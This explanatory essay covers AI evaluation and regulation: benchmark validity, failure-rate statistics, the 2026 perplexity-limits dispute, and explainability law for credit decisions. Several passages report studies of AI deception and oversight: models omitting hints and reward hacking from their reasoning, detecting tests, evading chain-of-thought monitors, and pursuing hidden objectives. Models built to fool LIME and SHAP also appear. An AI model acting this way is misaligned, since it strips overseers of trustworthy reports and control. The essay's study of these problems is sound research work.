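Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome people care about, such as the number of crimes a chatbot helped commit. It is the kind of validity that matters most to a regulator, and it is the hardest to establish because few people record such outcomes.

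A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 systematic review by Bean and colleagues, covered 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. 29 expert reviewers assessed them using the same set of questions. About half of the benchmarks aimed to measure an abstract idea, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining it clearly. Only 16 per cent of the studies used statistical methods to compare models.

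The missing statistics matter because small differences are often due to chance. If one model answers 82 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly and another 80 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 percentage points, so the second model could still be better.

Bean and colleagues also warn against reusing questions just because they are convenient. A mathematics exam for students without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not show how well the model handles large numbers. The review covers benchmarks that researchers published at conferences. Official tests might be better, but regulators who need a measure quickly are likely to start with the published ones.

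### The arithmetic of rare failures

A valid measure still needs enough trials, and rare failures need a great many. Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

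If a system completes n trials without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n when n is large. After 1,000 such trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The invented medical chatbot that seriously harms 2 users in every 100,000 would have an 82 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 trials without a failure. That result would support only the claim that it seriously harms at most 30 users in 100,000, which is six times the rate for the nurses and doctors it replaced. Showing that it was safer than the staff for speakers of a minority language would take 60,000 failure-free trials in that language alone.

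If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need some 474,000 trials to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A chatbot with a true rate of 1 in 200,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure.

Someone also has to judge every answer. At ten minutes each, reviewing 300,000 consultations would take a clinician 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. Developers often use a second AI model to judge the answers instead. If that model misses a fifth of the failures, the testers need 375,000 consultations without a detected failure to reach the same bound.

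Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, did the same calculation for driverless cars in 2016. American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no more dangerous than existing traffic. Waymo's analysis covered roughly that distance, which took the company years to accumulate.

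All of these numbers hold only if the system stays the same. After each retraining, the testers have to repeat the trials or argue that the old ones still apply, and the 3/n rule does not measure how similar the old and new versions are.

The trials must also be independent. Testers can easily produce 300,000 questions by writing 300 and having software generate 1,000 variants of each. But if the chatbot handles all the variants of a question in the same way, the testers have in effect run only 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100.

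The bound also holds only for cases like those in the test. Suppose 1 per cent of real consultations concern medicine doses for infants, and the test included none. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100 such consultations, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the limit, yet it could still pass every test case. Deliberate misuse is even harder to sample, because attackers search for the requests that work. Recent models also often detect when they are being tested, so a clean record may not show how they behave in use.

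### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The refusal rate shows how this happens. When approval doesn't depend on it, a high rate may be a fair sign of a careful developer, since careful developers train their models to decline dangerous requests. Once approval depends on the rate, the easiest way to raise it is to train the model on the kinds of wording that testers use. This raises the score without making the chatbot safer, since it may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program yet answer a dangerous request in unfamiliar wording.

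A developer can overstate a chatbot's safety without being dishonest. Suppose a developer builds 50 versions of a chatbot that would each refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests in the long run, and tests each on 500 requests. The scores will vary by chance, and if the errors are independent, the best version will score about 93 per cent. A developer who releases that version and accurately reports its score will still overstate its long-run refusal rate by about three percentage points.

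Companies also prepare special versions of their models for tests. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. The experimental version came second, and the downloadable version later came 32nd.

Regulators can slow the decline by keeping test questions secret and replacing them often, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from criticising the questions.

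### The dispute over perplexity

In November and December 2026, two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disagreed publicly about whether perplexity could safely become a target. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text.

A language model reads text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N,

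perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all N tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

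In this dispute, "loss" means the loss developers measure after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers' many other techniques mostly harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text. Perplexity could therefore serve as a common metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Pachocki also published the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early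 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. The essay therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example of such a milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

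OpenAI turned this into a broader proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ".

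Altman and Brockman thus supplied a property and a measure, but left out much of the rest of a regulatory test. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

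Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but described three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

The main drawback is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

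| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not the upper bound that a limit requires.

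Kaplan's second point was that developers could easily game the measure. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argued that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. His third point was that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make a model depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which it trains models, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

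Kaplan would keep tracking loss but also measure a model's capability after all its training, test whether it can evade monitoring, and estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the figures.

Kaplan is right that loss alone cannot set the limit, as OpenAI's own models show. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" leaves room for a remedy, but the limit would then depend heavily on those measurements. Ivanov estimated how heavily in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier of such models, with a 95 per cent range of 35 to 75 per cent. If this held for the leading companies' models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if the cap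 drove developers to focus on other methods. Halving the speed would give safety research more time, but it would not limit how far AI eventually exceeds human ability.

The charge that developers could game perplexity is harder to assess. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a developer deliberately worsens its model's score on a particular dataset. A cap would give a company near the limit a reason to do this, because it would benefit from a bad score. Until now, developers have tracked loss in order to reduce it and have gained nothing by making their models look worse.

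Comparing companies raises a more technical problem. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability to a passage, for a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second looks closer to a limit even though both predict equally well. OpenAI researchers replied that adjusting for this is easy. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct the difference, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text, and each currently uses its own.

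The perplexity scale also has no useful mark for human ability, which OpenAI wants to use as the reference point. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models of the time. By this measure, AI passed people years ago, when it was still much worse than them at most jobs. Someone would have to work out which loss corresponds to which abilities, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted where on the scale particular capabilities would appear. Perplexity has weak criterion validity for this purpose.

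*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial explainer, describes how the method behind Kaplan's capability score estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together and places them on one scale, so a model need not take every test. But the size of a step on that scale depends on modelling assumptions, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*. As with IQ, ten points at one level need not represent the same gain as ten points at another. The table can support the claim that o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5, but not a claim about how much more.

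Computing power, the measure legislators have used so far, is also becoming less useful. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier models assume developers improve models by scaling up pretraining, just as companies were turning to models that reason longer before they answer. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations the way the law does, most of those models are not frontier models under SB 53.

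OpenAI and Anthropic agree that a limit should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. This criterion is closer to the underlying worry than skill at predicting text, and it suggests testing directly whether people can monitor the models. Both companies would be bound by any measure they persuaded others to adopt, so a government would have reason to ask someone else to check their choice.

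### Whether anyone can certify trust

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, argue that trustworthiness is a relation between people, which develops over time and depends on honesty, respect and responsiveness. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through their relationships with others. In their view, efforts to measure trustworthiness start from a mistake because they treat it as a property that a system can have by meeting legal, ethical and technical standards.

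On this view, a patient who uses a medical chatbot is trusting the hospital that chose it, the clinicians who endorse it and the company that made it. A community that a health service has treated badly may have good reason to distrust its chatbot, even if the chatbot passes every test. Amugongo and colleagues see this distrust as a legitimate response to injustice rather than a fault to correct. They want developers to work with communities throughout a system's life, and to record whom they consulted and how those people's values shaped the design.

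Regulators need tests of whether reliance on a system is warranted, meaning whether people have good enough grounds to depend on it for a particular purpose. This is a narrower task than building a relationship of trust. Passengers can reasonably rely on a lift that an inspector has checked, without any relationship with its manufacturer. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust, and for that people need evidence about whether someone or something deserves it.

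The reply answers the claim that certification is pointless, but it leaves parts of the objection unanswered. One group may be justified in relying on a system when another is not, as the chatbot's record with minority-language speakers shows, and testers may not know which failures matter to a community unless they ask its members. People who rely on a system also need someone to be accountable when it fails, and measuring its failure rate does not meet that need.

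The objection is therefore a good reason to certify something narrower than "trustworthiness". A certificate for the medical chatbot could state the version, the language, the age group and the upper bound on its rate of serious harm in that group. It could also name the organisation that a harmed patient can hold responsible.

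## Testing whether people can understand an AI system

To hold an organisation responsible for an AI system's mistake, a patient or a loan applicant needs some idea of what the system did. India's Understandable by Design principle mentions only users and regulators, but at least four groups need that knowledge, each for a different purpose.

When a bank uses a model to score loan applications, a refused applicant needs to know enough to spot an error in the data, argue against the refusal or make a better application next time. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow or override each score, so the officer most needs to know where the model tends to go wrong. An auditor has to find out whether the model works as the bank describes and whether the refusal letters give the real reasons. The regulator has to decide whether the bank has broken a rule, and may have to defend that decision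 in court.

The model's code would help the auditor, but most applicants would not understand it. A letter that gives low savings as the reason for a refusal may be all that an applicant wants, but an auditor cannot tell from the letter whether that was the real reason.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act covers the professional and the affected person in separate articles. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, concerns deployers, the organisations that use a system. Developers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply instructions that deployers can understand, covering accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a developer whose system has no such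 ability may have little to write.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people significantly harmed by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, but only where no other EU law already provides it.

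Neither article is fully usable yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Article 13 duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The right to an explanation starts on 2 August 2026, according to the same site's *Article 86*, and legislators did not postpone it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear what a refused applicant can do with the right before then.

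A court in Sofia has already asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what Article 86 entitles a consumer to learn from a service provider (*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). The CJEU rejected a second request in the same dispute, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2025), because the Sofia court had supplied too little information. Another pending case, which EU Law Radar describes, bears directly on testing because it concerns whether a company satisfies the right if an expert has checked the AI's result using professional skill and experience. If so, the applicant might receive an assurance instead of an explanation. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) argued in May that neither C-806/24 nor this case could succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet".

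For now, an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is more useful. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, since a 2023 judgment, a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

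In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled much of what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score, which showed that her credit was very good.

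An Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had treated her consistently.

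The CJEU, by contrast, held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company also cannot refuse to give an explanation because its system is too complicated. The CJEU suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

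If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled against an Austrian law that normally denied access in such cases.

This arrangement sensibly gives CK a short explanation she can use and lets an official check it against the formula. She needed that check because the explanation she received appeared to be false. She could tell only because a very good score did not fit with a refusal, and most people given a false explanation will have no such clue. The judgment also doesn't require anyone to check whether recipients understand what they are told. The right could change if legislators amend the GDPR's article on automated decisions, which the Commission proposed to reword in November 2025.

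### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have for decades required American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and an applicant who is refused is entitled to the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

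The commentary is more specific than anything in the European texts, but it requires little explanation. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

In its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB confirmed that the duty applies even when an algorithm is so complex that the lender cannot identify the reasons. It withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025 through *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025). PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists another withdrawn circular, on how lenders should use the bureau's sample refusal forms. The duty still applies because it is in the regulation, but the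 official statement that lenders cannot use a model's opacity as an excuse is no longer in force.

Other parts of Regulation B are in dispute. In October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued over the CFPB's removal or narrowing of three of the regulation's protections (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The changes the bureau proposed a year earlier did not concern reasons for refusal, but they included ending lenders' liability for neutral policies that disproportionately exclude a protected group. Refusal letters are one way people detect such policies.

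From 1 January 2027, Colorado will give companies 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the automated system's role in plain language, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The consumer can then correct wrong data and ask for human review. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) says that banks will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to turn them down. The state had adopted its detailed rules by early December, and PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they cover loan servicing and debt collection as well as lending.

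### Two correct explanations of one refusal

A lender that has to name its principal reasons usually finds them with feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs, or features. The method compares the applicant with a baseline, here a reference applicant, and calculates how much each feature contributed to the difference between their outputs.

Suppose a lender uses the score

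f = 2a + b

where a is the number of years in the current job and b is savings in thousands of dollars. The pass mark is 15. An applicant with three years in the job and $2,000 in savings has a = 3 and b = 2, which gives a score of 8 and a refusal.

In a linear score like this, each feature contributes its weight multiplied by the applicant's value minus the baseline value. Against a baseline of (5, 5), the job contributes 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 and savings contribute 2 − 5 = −3. These add up to −7, the difference between the applicant's 8 points and the baseline's 15.

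| Baseline (a, b) | Baseline's score | Contribution of a, years in job | Contribution of b, savings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 15 | −4 | −3 | Years in job |
| (5, 8) | 18 | −4 | −6 | Savings |

Both explanations are correct. The lender used the same model, applicant and arithmetic for both, and changed only the person it compared the applicant with.

European law does not specify a baseline. The CFPB's commentary comes closer to specifying one than most rules do, but it accepts two. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose people who barely pass average 5 points for their job and 5 for savings, while all applicants average 5 and 8. The first method then puts the job at the top of the list, and the second puts savings at the top. The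 commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either method.

If there were only two features, the lender would list both, but when there are 60 and the lender can give only four reasons, the choice of baseline can determine which reasons the applicant sees. A lender that wanted to leave out a factor could look for a permitted baseline that ranks that factor fifth.

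Most credit models are more complicated than a weighted sum, so a feature's contribution also depends on the order in which the features are changed. Suppose the score is a × b. Moving from the baseline (5, 5) to the applicant's (3, 2) lowers it from 25 to 6. If a changes first, it accounts for 10 points of the drop and b for 9. If b changes first, it accounts for 15 points and a for 4. SHAP, a popular method based on an idea from game theory, averages over all possible orders, which attributes 7 points to a and 12 to b. Another method, LIME, runs many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data through the model and fits a weighted sum to the results. The two methods can rank the same features differently because they measure slightly different things.

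The CJEU has suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, does not require a reference applicant. Under the original score, the applicant would have passed with $9,000 in savings or with six and a half years in the job. Knowing this is more useful to a loan applicant than a list of contributions. But the lender still has to choose which counterfactual to send. Another year and a half in the job together with $4,000 more in savings would also have been enough, and some changes are beyond an applicant's control.

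### Whether an explanation matches the system

When lenders and hospitals explain complex models, the choice of method often changes the explanation. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods on models trained with four real datasets. The methods often differed on which features ranked highest, the order of those features, and whether each one counted for or against the result. Data scientists interviewed for the study ran into such disagreements in their own work and mostly settled them by rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method.

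Disagreement alone does not show that any method is wrong, as the two baselines illustrate, but other experiments have found methods that are wrong. Adebayo, Gilmer, Muelly and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heat maps that highlight the parts of a picture on which an image classifier supposedly relied. They erased what the classifier had learned by replacing its settings with random numbers. Some methods still produced nearly the same heat maps, so those maps could not have been explaining what the classifier had learned. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture.

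A company can also cheat by designing a model to mislead explanation tools. Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that predicted reoffending purely from a defendant's race. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered records, which often look unlike those of real people. The researchers added a component that recognised such records and applied a harmless rule to them. The explanations then pointed to an irrelevant feature, while the model still judged real defendants by race. Volkswagen's software cheated on emissions tests in the same way, by detecting when a car was being tested. An auditor who only reads a company's explanations, or runs a standard tool that the company knows about, can miss this kind of cheating.

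### The reasoning that language models write out

Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer, which appears to offer an easier solution. A bank that used one to review loan files could send that text to the applicant, but the text would satisfy the CJEU's standard only if it described what actually produced the decision.

Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an honest account would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accounts mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and those of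 DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Accounts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so a reader could not use length or detail as a sign of honesty.

The same researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring gave full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned exploiting it less than 2 per cent of the time.

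Hints are artificial, and models fail less often on ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this on 13 per cent of the pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so on 0.04 per cent.

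Written reasoning is more dependable when a model cannot do the task without it. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it usually has to write out a long calculation or a plan with many steps. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models that needed to write out their reasoning could hide their intentions from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions on how to do it.

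This difference matters for the choice of audience. An auditor searching thousands of transcripts for signs of misconduct can benefit from reasoning that is usually revealing, but a refused applicant has only one letter and needs it to be accurate. A bias for or against a group of applicants also resembles a hint more than a long calculation, since a model can act on it without writing it down. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so a regulator would have to repeat the tests on whichever model a bank uses.

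### Whether explanations help people

Even an accurate explanation may not improve anyone's decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula. The formula used either two features or eight.

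People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's price for a new apartment. But they were no better at judging when to follow its advice, and they were worse at noticing large mistakes. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected that price less than those who could not, possibly because the details distracted them.

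Explanations can also persuade people of wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

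Doctors have the same difficulty. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure, including chest X-rays. Without AI, their assessments were right 73 per cent of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions from a normal model or a deliberately biased one, which might predict pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray, which should have exposed a biased model by highlighting parts unrelated to the illness.

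| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 |
| Normal model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study used written cases instead of real patients, and better explanations than heat maps might help more. Still, the result casts doubt on rules that rely on professionals to catch a model's mistakes once they have an explanation, which is much of the reasoning behind Article 13.

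Some explanations help people predict a model's answers on some tasks. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 people with some training in computing or statistics. The participants tried to predict a model's answers first without explanations and then with them. One kind, LIME, raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points when the model used tabular data about people's work and education, but none of the five clearly helped them predict a model's answers about film reviews. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped them.

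That last result casts doubt on the EU assessment list's suggestion to survey users on whether they understand a system's decisions. Such a survey has weak construct validity because it measures how well people feel they understand, rather than whether they do.

### What a workable test could look like

A better test would give people a task they can complete only if they understand the system. The table gives a possible task for each audience in the bank example.

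| Who is tested | Task | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Find a planted error in a file and contest the refusal | Wrong refusals that the bank reverses |
| Loan officer | Follow or override a set of scores, some of them wrong | Wrong scores overridden and right scores followed |
| Auditor | Find a flaw that someone has hidden in a copy of the model | Flaws found, and false alarms |
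| Regulator | Decide from the bank's file whether it complied | How often officials working separately reach the same correct verdict |

The clinicians' experiment is already close to the loan officer's test. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried a version of the auditor's test. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data.

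For applicants, the simplest option is a prediction test. Testers show one group a refusal letter and ask whether the bank would have accepted the same applicant with, say, $4,000 more in savings. A second group answers without the letter. People can often guess that more savings would help, so testers must measure how much more accurate the first group is than the second.

Testing whether people can contest a decision is closer to the law's purpose, which the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes as enabling a person to "understand and challenge" a decision. The tester has to count reversals of both wrong and correct decisions. Suppose 100 volunteers receive refusals caused by a planted error and another 100 receive correct refusals. If a new letter from the bank raises reversals from 20 to 55 in the first group, but also from 5 to 40 in the second, it has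 only made the bank give way to more complaints.

Neither test shows that an explanation is true. A clear but false letter could help readers predict the bank's decisions in the cases that the tester chose. The auditor therefore also needs to change the factor named in the letter, run the file through the model again and check whether the result changes as the letter implies. To guard against the trick that fooled LIME and SHAP, the altered files have to look like real applications, and the bank should not be able to tell them from ordinary ones.

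These tests cost more than reading documents. If 60 per cent of people predict correctly without the letter and 70 per cent with it, a tester who asks each person one question needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Paying all 700 participants £15 each would cost about £10,500, and paying doctors £100 each would cost about £70,000. Testers need somewhat fewer people if they ask each one several questions. The bank would have to repeat the test after major changes to the model, and in every language in which it lends.

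Volunteers also differ from real applicants. They have time and no money at stake, and the people letters most often fail, those who read poorly or distrust banks, are less likely to sign up. A test of whether people can contest a decision measures the bank's complaints desk as well as its letters. It cannot help someone whom the bank refused correctly under an unfair rule.

Someone still has to choose the pass mark, and a number alone doesn't make the test precise. A hypothetical rule might require 160 of 200 refused applicants to name the main reason for their refusal. But the same applicant can have a different main reason under each of the CFPB's two baselines, so the rule would have to specify the baseline before anyone could mark the answers.

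### Simple models or better testing

Some researchers would avoid explanations of complex models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an explanation produced after the fact must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. For decisions such as bail and credit, Rudin wants models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or points. Rudin also denies that such models are usually less accurate when the data come in tables of meaningful features.

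A medical example supports this view. Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted which of about 14,000 pneumonia patients would die. Their readable model was slightly more accurate than a random forest, a standard opaque method. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the readable model ranked the one who died as higher-risk about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the random forest. Doctors reading the model could see that it treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

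The opposing view is that showing a system works matters more than explaining how. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), argued that today's explanations cannot justify individual decisions, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. A rule that allowed only readable models would also exclude most systems that interpret scans or text, and no readable model does those tasks with similar accuracy.

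The asthma case shows why it helps to read a model as well as test it. The flawed pattern would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. The only test that would have exposed the mistake was a trial of the model in use, like a drug trial, and some patients might have died in it. Reading the model was quicker and safer. But the apartment experiment shows that people can read a model and overlook its errors, so a readable model still needs testing.

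London's comparison also fits medicine better than lending. A patient and a doctor both want the treatment to work, so evidence that it works gives the patient most of what they need. A refused loan applicant, whose interests differ from the bank's, needs grounds for an appeal. Evidence that the bank's model is right 95 per cent of the time does not provide them, and the applicant may be among the other 5 per cent.

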